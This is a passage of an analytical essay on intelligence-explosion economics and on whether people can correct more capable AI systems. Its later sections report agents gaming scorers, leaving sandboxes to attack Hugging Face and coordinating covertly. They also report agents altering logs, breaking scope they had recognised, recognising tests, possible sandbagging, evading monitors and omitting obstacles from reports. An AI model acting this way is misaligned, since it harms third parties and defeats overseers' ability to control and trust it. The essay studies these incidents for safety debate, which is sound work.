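A superintelligence might try to replace people by simulating them. The post *AI Needs Us?* accepts that a rough model of human behaviour would be enough for routine purposes, but argues that it would miss rare events, such as a small innovation that changes a whole society. This is a serious problem for creativity, because a model of typical behaviour may leave out the unusual people who have new ideas. If a simulation detailed enough to include them would contain conscious people, as the post suggests, the superintelligence would have made more people instead of finding a substitute for them.

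If so, a collective that relied on such simulations would still depend on human minds, but not on the people alive today. It could run a few thousand simulated inventors and let everyone else die. Running them might at first cost more than employing living inventors, which would give the living a temporary advantage. The reply shows a permanent need for human minds only if no other kind of mind could supply equally valuable ideas, and the possibility that accurate simulations are people doesn't establish that.

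Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar outcome in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* An AI that values its history might keep digital records of people, or occasionally run copies of them under controlled conditions. They think a superintelligence would more likely kill everyone, and they regard most of these other endings as unhappy.

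## Whether AI research can accelerate itself

How much time people would have to prepare for a superintelligence depends largely on whether AI research would speed up once AI systems did all of it. Each improvement gives a company more or better artificial researchers, but it also leaves harder discoveries to make, which was Thorstad's main reason for expecting a slowdown. Economists model these two effects with a short equation, and most attempts to estimate the chance of an intelligence explosion start from it.

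### The basic model

Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software. When *A* doubles, a company needs only half the computing power to get the same performance. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, write the speed at which *A* improves as

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

Here *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and is lower if they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly discoveries get harder as the software improves.

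Now suppose AI does all the research, running on a fixed stock of chips. Software that is twice as efficient lets those chips run twice as many artificial researchers, so *E* rises in proportion to *A*. Replacing *E* with *A* in the equation and dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate proportional to *A*^(λ − β). Researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to research, or *r*. In the long run, it is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research labour doubles. Chan and colleagues use 1.01 for β. Rounding β to 1 makes the growth rate proportional to *A*^(*r* − 1), so each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − *r*) times as long as the one before.

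Suppose that the first doubling after full automation takes three months. Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024, and the time they take depends heavily on *r*:

| *r* | Length of each doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter than the last | 26 days | 17 months |
| 1 | Same as the last | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.7 | 23% longer than the last | 19½ months | 91 months |

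At *r* = 1.2, an endless series of doublings would fit into 23 months, so the model has a mathematical singularity. Chan and colleagues point out that *r* must eventually fall below 1 because AI will run into physical limits, though nobody knows how far away those are. At *r* = 0.7, the software still becomes a thousand times more efficient, but this takes seven and a half years instead of a year and a half, which gives governments more time to respond.

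The artificial workforce could number in the millions from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) a day. In one test, AI models produced about 500,000 tokens on tasks that allowed up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands the leading companies now employ. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes an AI system with expert skill would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

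### Estimates of the returns

No company has a fully automated laboratory in which to measure *r*, so researchers estimate it from the history of human research. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, Ho and Whitfill (2025) compared improvements in a field's software with growth in the number of papers published, which they used as a stand-in for research effort. Their central estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models ran from 1.2 to 1.9. For language models, the 90% range was 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold of 1. The ranges for the other two fields extended down to 0.73 and 0.38. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, had also concluded that feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

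Chan and colleagues average the three fields and calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. They start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. After about a year and a half, research would run ten times as fast as today.

The only obstacle this projection includes is diminishing returns. By the ninth doubling, efficiency would have to double every two weeks, but a single large training run can now take three months or more. Companies might avoid the wait by repeatedly improving a model they had already trained, and more efficient software could shorten the runs. Chan and colleagues think it is unclear how much these remedies would help.

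The estimates of *r* are also poorly supported. Counting papers on language models leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, modern language models use connections that let signals skip layers of the network, an idea inspired by work in computer vision. Including such outside research could raise *r*, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so the same progress would have come from slower growth in effort. On the other hand, computing power grew rapidly over the same years. If some software improvements worked only because of the extra chips, the estimates overstate the contribution of research labour.

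Ho and Whitfill tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. They estimated that software efficiency doubled about 1.6 times a year, while research input, weighted two-thirds computing and one-third staff, doubled about 1.7 times. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of about 0.96, just below the threshold. The difference between 0.96 and 1.2 is small compared with the uncertainty in either number, but the two values imply opposite outcomes.

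The equation may be a poor guide at such speeds. Economists developed it for whole economies, where research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year. It sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that unlimited researchers could finish an unlimited amount of work in five minutes, even if some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

### The limit set by computing power

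AI researchers test their ideas by running experiments on chips. Better software would multiply the researchers without adding a single chip, so experiments could become the bottleneck. Economists model such a situation with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. If computing power *K* and research labour *L* have equal weight, it is

*Y* = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where *Y* is the pace of progress and ρ describes how well one input can replace the other. Let *K*, *L* and *Y* all start at 1, and keep *K* fixed while *L* grows without limit. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero and *Y* approaches 2^(−1/ρ). With ρ = −1, the pace can never exceed twice its starting value. With ρ = −0.2, the ceiling is 32 times, and a thousandfold increase in labour raises the pace only about tenfold.

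*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, reports that estimates of ρ elsewhere in the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15. An estimate of −0.4, from American manufacturing, would cap AI progress at about six times its present pace. Even a sixfold speed-up would matter for human control. Two years of research at that pace would deliver twelve years' worth of progress at the present rate, though research would slow down again as discoveries got harder.

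The essay gives several reasons to expect a higher ceiling in AI research. The economic estimates come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it many thousandfold. The estimates also cover only additional workers, and cleverer ones might waste fewer experiments. Doubling the efficiency of software also lets a company run twice as many experiments of a given quality on the same chips. The essay's most likely range for ρ is −0.2 to 0, and it gives a 10–40% chance that effective computing power for training could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware.

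A sceptic can reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count, because methods that work on a small model may fail on a large one. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show how much this matters. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, so they could use changes in the companies' mix of chips and staff to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can readily replace the other and below 1 when each needs the other.

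The first model counted all research computing and gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour could readily replace chips. The second counted only how many experiments a company could afford to run at near the size of the largest training runs. Those experiments had become more expensive relative to wages because the training runs grew so fast. This model gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

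The data cannot settle which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used one-third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The two sources may define research and training differently. Using the wrong ratio would not bias the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but a change in the true ratio over the decade could overturn them.

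Forethought's essay offers historical evidence against the second model. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of experiments possible at close to the largest scale has fallen over the past ten years, without an obvious slowdown in software progress. However, some of that progress may have depended on the growth of the largest runs. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports research suggesting that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing power to find and test.

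Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case with ρ = 0, in which fixed computing power slows progress but does not cap it. They give computing two-thirds of the weight in research, so increasing labour alone has a third of the usual effect. This divides every estimate of *r* by three, and the range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes roughly 0.4 to 0.6. At *r* = 0.5, the ten doublings in the earlier example would take almost nineteen years. The same historical estimates therefore support either a tenfold acceleration in a year and a half or a loop that slows from the beginning, depending on how much software progress still requires new chips.

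### Tasks that AI does badly

Human work, like chips, could limit how much AI research speeds up. By Thorstad's arithmetic, if a tenth of the work stayed at human speed, research could go at most ten times as fast as it does now. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two separate effects of better AI technology. It lets each chip do more research, and it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Making the same AI system cheaper to run would leave the tenfold limit in place, but a more capable system that cut the human share to a twentieth would raise the limit to twentyfold.

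Progress might also stall after AI accelerates one part of research. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, overall efficiency would double once and then stop rising. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most where a program can easily check the result, such as making existing software run faster, and less with designing new kinds of model.

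A spurt could still produce systems with dangerous skills. Work in software development and mathematics is easy to check, so AI could become superhuman in those fields while improving slowly in politics or biology. Chan and colleagues think such uneven progress might give society more time to respond. But a system could cause serious trouble through hacking even if it were weak at biology.

Training data presents a similar problem. On current trends, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace of progress, and people may be unable to write useful examples for systems that know more than they do. In mathematics and programming, systems can instead generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. A system doing AI research could likewise change a training program and measure the effect, whereas experiments in biology may have to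 wait for cells to grow.

### Fast growth without a closed loop

Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: recursive improvement, scaling up present methods, finding a new paradigm, and connecting large numbers of AI agents into a collective. Developers could pursue all four at once.

Their estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year comes from multiplying three trends. Chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computing per dollar each year, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient:

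1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this down to ten. A loop in software alone affects only the last factor. If spending and chip technology stood still, effective computing power would grow threefold a year instead of elevenfold, and algorithms would have to improve about 2.2 times as fast as now to make up the difference. So AI could automate a good deal of research without any visible acceleration if the supply of chips stopped growing at the same time.

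Thorstad's examples of roughly linear gains suggest that rapid growth in computing power does not guarantee equally rapid growth in ability. Genewein and colleagues say no one can know in advance whether AI will follow that pattern, or when obstacles such as a shortage of good data will begin to slow the research.

In practice, companies are still buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second, slower loop, in which better AI earns more revenue or attracts more investment, and the money buys more computing power, which produces better AI. This loop would loosen the limit on experiments, but it depends on construction, electricity and public consent. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

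### What the measurements of 2026 show

METR tracks the length of tasks that an AI system can complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months until 2024, and has since doubled about every three months. Chan and colleagues note that if the faster trend continues, AI would be able to complete research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. The forecast depends heavily on which trend is used, since two years of growth would multiply the horizon by 256 at the faster rate and by about 11 at the slower one.

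METR's test has also reached its limit. In May 2026 METR put the horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks give unreliable readings above that level. Even a perfect test would not show why the horizon was growing. Companies were spending more on computing power throughout the period, so larger budgets could make the curve steeper even if AI systems contributed nothing to the research.

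Anthropic reports that the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", meaning it completes the work with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If Claude finished that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research overall would be only about 1.35 times as fast. The share could also rise without speeding up research if Claude took on extra work that nobody would have paid a person to do.

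Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a similar rise at OpenAI, where the median researcher's daily spending on AI assistance went from almost nothing in February to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that spending jumped in late July because staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. The figures are good evidence that researchers find the systems useful, since the company pays for them, but they don't measure research output.

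Anthropic has also compared Claude's research decisions with those of its staff. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models. This is evidence about judgement as well as speed. However, choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than finding a project worth starting, and agents have had less success with open-ended research.

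One experiment tested output more directly, using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In that contest, 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how METR gave six AI models the software as it stood in March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 improving it. The AI agents made only small contributions. METR estimated, very roughly, that human contributors needed about 16 hours of work, worth $2,500, for each further one percent improvement, so $10,000 of human work would yield about four percent.

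*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but can reach only the low branches. On this view, an agent can save a researcher a lot of work at the start of a project and then get stuck. Better agents reach higher branches, so the important measurement is how quickly their reach grows compared with how quickly the low branches empty.

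Together, these measurements show that AI already does a substantial part of AI research, but its effect on the overall pace remains uncertain. METR found in November that the pace at Anthropic had roughly doubled, but this finding cannot show how much of the increase came from AI systems and how much from the growth in computing power that critics pointed to.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

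To separate those causes, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration". In their model, full automation is not enough to produce it, because discoveries may get harder faster than the machines improve. Good had assumed that an explosion would follow once machines could design better machines.

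They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. On past data, doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. They also estimate that efficiency and research effort have grown at about the same rate, so *r* is roughly 1 when people, chips and AI systems all count as research effort. Acceleration can then sustain itself only if the ability gained from each doubling of efficiency at least doubles research effort. This means each point must raise research effort by about 15%.

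The actual figure appears to be lower. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's models gained 16 points. In a survey, the company's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues treat this as the gain over the whole period, which is about 9% a point (1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4). At 15% a point, the reported gain would have been more than ninefold. Even fourfold is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and because faster engineers do not speed up experiments that are waiting for chips.

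The conclusion that the feedback is still too weak depends on rough inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of tenfold. Using tenfold, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7% a point, which is below the same 9%. The threshold could just as well be higher than they calculate. If total research effort is growing faster than they assume, each unit of effort yields less, which raises the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that staff used for AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

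METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the researchers, therefore calls the calibration "very loose" and says they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They think the most uncertain part of the calculation is how more capable models affect the rate of algorithmic progress. The 9% is also an average over more than a year in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest points may have been worth more than the early ones.

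Chan and colleagues cite this work and conclude that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Their paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, so serious concern about an intelligence explosion now extends to people inside the field. But their agreement adds little evidence beyond the measurements, because the paper takes its values of *r* from Ho and Whitfill. Whitfill also helped write both the study of computing limits and the calculation of the threshold, so one mistaken assumption about how AI research works could affect several of these results.

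Forecasts differ widely too. In a METR survey from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median "superforecaster" (someone with an excellent record of prediction) gave 8%. In May 2026 Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. These forecasts do not necessarily conflict, since a system could build its successor unaided but take as long as people do now.

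### How to tell whether the loop has closed

A closed loop could mean that AI does all the research, or that the research accelerates without outside help. A company could test the first by withdrawing its researchers from several randomly chosen projects and seeing whether those projects advanced as quickly as the others. It could test the second by holding its computing power constant over several generations of models and recording how long each doubling of efficiency took. If AI did all the research and each doubling took less time than the last, the loop would have closed in both senses.

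One short doubling would not be enough, because the faster growth could be temporary. The tests would also have to include abilities that nobody had optimised for, or a company might mistake better scores on programming tasks for a general rise in ability. A growing share of AI-written code would not prove either kind of closure.

No company is likely to freeze its supply of chips while its rivals expand theirs, so outsiders would probably have to estimate what would have happened with constant computing power. To make this easier, Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish the computing power they use to train each new model, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to show how much progress they can make with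 fewer chips. Most of the evidence exists only inside the companies, so Chan and colleagues want governments to require standard reports and consider placing independent auditors there.

Even good data could arrive late. At *r* = 1.2, each doubling takes only 13% less time than the one before, which an imprecise measurement could easily miss. If the first doubling takes three months, the first four take about ten months in total. The fifth takes little more than half as long as the first, but by the time it begins, the software is already sixteen times as efficient as it was originally.

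## Whether people can correct systems more capable than themselves

Late evidence of an intelligence explosion would be less dangerous if people could still correct the systems it produced. To correct a system, somebody has to notice that it is doing something wrong, find out why, stop it if necessary, change it, and check that the change worked. People can often do all this with today's AI, which is better than most of them at some tasks and worse at others. To keep control after an explosion, they would have to remain able to do each step as the gap in ability between them and the systems widened.

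Overseers don't need to be as capable as a system in every respect, since checking work is often easier than doing it. Someone who could never have found a proof may still be able to follow it line by line. But anyone who approves a million lines of code must be confident that none of them contains a hidden weakness, and finding a well-hidden weakness can take as much skill as creating it. How much more capable a system can be before people can no longer oversee it therefore depends on how hard its work is to check.

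### What weaker systems can show

Suppose a company runs 1,000 safety tests on a model and sees no failures. If the tests are independent and resemble real use, the company can be 95% confident that the model fails less than about 0.3% of the time, because a model with that failure rate would pass all 1,000 only about one time in twenty (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This figure applies only to that model in situations like those tested. A model that can't find a flaw in its monitoring software won't exploit it, whatever its training has taught it, but a more capable successor may find the flaw quickly. The first model's clean record is therefore weak evidence about its successor.

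Failure to correct weaker systems doesn't prove that people will fail with stronger ones. A system may delete the wrong files because it misunderstood an instruction that a more capable one would have understood, or because the company left out a precaution that is easy to add. Engineers also learn from accidents, so a series of small ones could leave people better prepared. Failures are more worrying if they recur after repairs or become more common as systems improve.

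### Systems that recognise tests

The calculation about 1,000 tests also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, measured how often a model showed awareness that it was in a test. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one training run. This makes good test results harder to interpret, but it does not show that the model has an aim, since a model may recognise a test simply because the situation looks artificial.

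Suppose a model misbehaves in 4% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half of its tests, the developer will measure a failure rate of 2%. If the next version recognises 90% of its tests, the developer will measure 0.4%, an apparent fivefold improvement, even if the model misbehaves just as often in real use.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and reported that it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra did. The two models had similar scores on most tests of alignment, meaning whether a system does what its developers intend. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, argues that similar scores suggest alignment is getting worse, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them. He also suspects that the model deliberately underperformed on biology tests, where OpenAI found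 little progress but one outside evaluator found large improvements. That could explain the disagreement, as could differences between the tests.

A model that is aware of tests can still behave better in real work than in tests. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) describes OpenAI research on "metagaming", in which a model reasons about how it might be being evaluated. Models that did more of this heeded warnings more in real work than in similar test cases. A system planning Bostrom's treacherous turn would do the reverse. The finding is mildly reassuring about those models, but it also confirms that tests were a poor guide to how they behaved in real work.

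### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent received a program with a specified weakness and had to use that weakness to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the agents' full ability, and had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another. Agents still left messages for each other, went online and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

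METR and the safety research group Redwood Research sent three investigators to OpenAI for a total of six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board. But of the 533 agents that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in.

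The agents were trying to get a passing score. OpenAI says they attacked to find ready-made solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many agents had concluded that their tasks were impossible. No model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

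Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data without exploiting the specified weakness. They expected the scorer to check their method and disqualify them. They attacked another company to get around this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

The agents showed little sign of a lasting aim beyond the test, although they did not always pursue their own scores. Some ran experiments that risked ruining their own task because the results might help the others. OpenAI thinks this cooperation grew out of training in which agents had permission to work together, and it found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 66 as interested in shared infrastructure or login credentials. Such resources are useful for many goals,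 so this interest fits Bostrom's argument about convergent means, but the investigators did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

The most troubling evidence about whether people can correct such systems is that many agents recognised the limits they were breaking. Their instructions allowed them to exploit only the specified weakness. One agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another declined to take part, and a third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. But a search of about 1,300 records found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did.

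At least 20% of the agents in those records showed an interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% experimented with small alterations. They were trying to fool the scorer, and the investigators found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to hide from people. A false record could still mislead a person who read it later.

OpenAI calls the incident an outlier and attributes it to impossible tasks, agents that worked persistently for very long periods, and messages from other agents. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software from its products reduced agents' tendency to attack outside infrastructure by up to a hundredfold. If these protections cut the share of agents that attack from 20% to 0.2%, a company running 20,000 agents on similar tasks would still expect 40 to attack.

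### The UK institute's runs

Later that month the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, found similar behaviour in its own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute had given agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to find out what the agents could do. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The technical paper, which Willison quotes, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and says AISI knew of no real-world harm.

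These agents were trying to complete a cybersecurity challenge, so their actions are also better evidence that agents overreach when pursuing an assigned task than that they have aims of their own. Scientific American notes that AISI reported "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", but an agent can deceive people to complete an assigned task too.

The runs are weaker evidence of disobedience than the attack on Hugging Face because, according to the legal news service Out-Law, AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. A person might have known not to target strangers even without a stated rule against it. The 8% figure also can't be used as an estimate for ordinary use, where there would be more safeguards and fewer users would ask for help with hacking.

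AISI noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July. It opened an investigation within an hour, according to Cyber Daily, and stopped the tests. Correction worked here, although the agents had been acting outside their task for three days before AISI noticed.

### Stopping, repairing and starting again

OpenAI was slower to act. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack had emerged more than two months earlier, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company failed to act on. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. The company took the affected system offline on 5 July and restarted the tests two days later, after repairs. On 8 July agents found another way through.

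OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had cut off the agents' access. By then, many of the agents' runs had also ended. OpenAI then contained the activity still going on inside its own systems, but this was not what ended the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI did slow down somewhat afterwards. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack and early evidence that its forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. On 20 September, a research model in training exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models. Later that month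 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions count against the simplest version of the argument from competition, which holds that competition prevents any company from stopping. They also required fairly little sacrifice. The September pause lasted only 11 days, and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Stopping for a year while a rival carried on would be a much harder test.

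Before resuming training on 1 October, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its defences. The agents escaped from restricted environments by finding software flaws that nobody had known about, which OpenAI then repaired. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says it found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing, but a more capable agent might still find a difficult way.

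OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access. It calls this the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the company has also built a "control room" that can halt research work within 35 seconds of an order. In July, however, suspicious activity was detected only 11 days after the first messages on the board, and a faster switch would have made little difference while nobody knew to use it.

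Later reports show why outsiders should be cautious about the repairs. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research described several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). By then the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

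In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", a claim no court has tested yet. The same week, OpenAI announced agreements that give four outside evaluators deep access to its models and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions and whether existing safeguards would detect it. This independent access could show whether OpenAI's repairs work, which the company's own account of them can't do.

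### Using AI to align its successors

As systems produce more work than people can read, developers will have to rely on AI to check it. Wijk and colleagues already had to. Many of the agents' records ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them and select passages for human inspection. They could not have studied the incident in the time they had without it. But about 5% of the agents in the attack had used the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol also overlooked data and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. In one case, it did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

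AI has had some success in alignment research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its automated researchers had reduced all ten of the alignment failures they targeted. If this work could speed up along with the rest of AI research, safety would not have to fall behind. People might align one system, which would align a slightly more capable one, and so on. But Anthropic's result concerns failures that somebody had already identified and could measure, and a superintelligence might fail in ways that nobody has thought to look for.

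A chain of this kind also has to prevent errors from accumulating. Suppose that each generation has a 2% chance of acquiring a serious flaw in its goals, and that flaws are never repaired. The chance that the system is still sound after fifty generations is then

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

Now suppose that a flawed generation has a 50% chance of being followed by a sound one. In the long run, only about 4% of generations would be flawed (0.02 / 0.52). The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that the chain can tolerate occasional mistakes if something reliably repairs them. But a system with flawed goals may be the one doing the repairs.

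OpenAI describes this danger in its safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes. The company rates GPT-6.2 Astra as the first publicly released model to meet its "High" threshold for the ability to improve AI. Such a model could alter test results, produce unsuitable training data or mislead researchers about an experiment. Each action might look like ordinary work and do no immediate harm, but together they could undermine the safety measures for later models. Even without a secret plan, a model that optimized only for approval of its work might report that a safety experiment had succeeded when it had not. GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

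A second AI could check the first, but AI models tend to make the same mistakes, so it could miss some of the first one's errors. Developers could instead use an older model they have good reason to trust. The older model would probably be less likely to conspire with the new one, but it would also be less able to understand the new one's work and may not be capable enough to check it.

### What would have to be true of a superintelligence

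Some current systems break limits they have recognised when they can't complete a task within them. Most known cases occurred with safeguards off, and OpenAI's agents became more likely to break limits the longer they worked. People eventually stopped the systems and repaired the weaknesses they found, though OpenAI was late to notice what its agents were doing. Neither the attack on Hugging Face nor the British runs show a system resisting correction for the sake of a lasting aim of its own.

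People can recover more easily from a system whose only goal is a passing score on a test than from one with a lasting goal, because the first has no reason to continue once the test is over. But a powerful enough system could still do irreversible damage before the test ends. The argument that people could lose control of superintelligent systems therefore doesn't depend on those systems having lasting goals, although it is stronger if they do.

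The prediction that people will lose control of a superintelligence also assumes that systems will get better at evading correction faster than people, with whatever AI help they can trust, get better at correcting them. The prediction that people will stay in control assumes that oversight will keep up. The evidence so far does not establish either assumption. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, which is a bad sign, but the finding compares only two models.

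OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring companies to document a frontier model's safety before they continue training it with reinforcement learning. Ideally, the documentation would be a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company admits that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those in these industries, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. An argument that was sound for one model may therefore fail for the next.

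Developers could test how well oversight keeps up by planting known flaws in the work of successive models and measuring what share a fixed team of people and older models can find. If the team found 95% of the flaws in one generation's work, 80% in the next and 50% in the third, the developers would know that oversight was getting less effective while they could still stop. A steady 95% would be encouraging but less conclusive, because a superintelligence could hide flaws that no one on the team knew how to plant.

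## Whether AI runs short of new ideas without people

AI systems might still depend on people for ideas even if people could no longer check what the systems do. Researchers have looked for this dependence by training models on the output of earlier models, comparing human and machine writing, and letting AI do research with little help. The results differ by field, largely because AI can judge which ideas are good without people in some fields but not in others.

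### How models collapse

Language models learn mostly from text on the internet, and models now write some of that text, so each generation learns partly from the one before. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, showed how this can make models lose the variety in the original human writing, a process they called model collapse.

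Suppose one battery paper in a thousand discusses sodium, and a model reproduces the frequencies in its training data perfectly. It writes 1,000 papers, and the next model is trained only on those. The chance that none of them discusses sodium is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If none does, neither the next model nor its successors will ever mention sodium. If some do, there is a similar risk of losing the topic in the next round.

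Common topics last longer, but their shares also change by chance. On average, the probability that two randomly chosen papers discuss different topics falls by a thousandth of its value each generation, so after a thousand generations it is about 37% of what it was at the start. Eventually every paper discusses the same topic.

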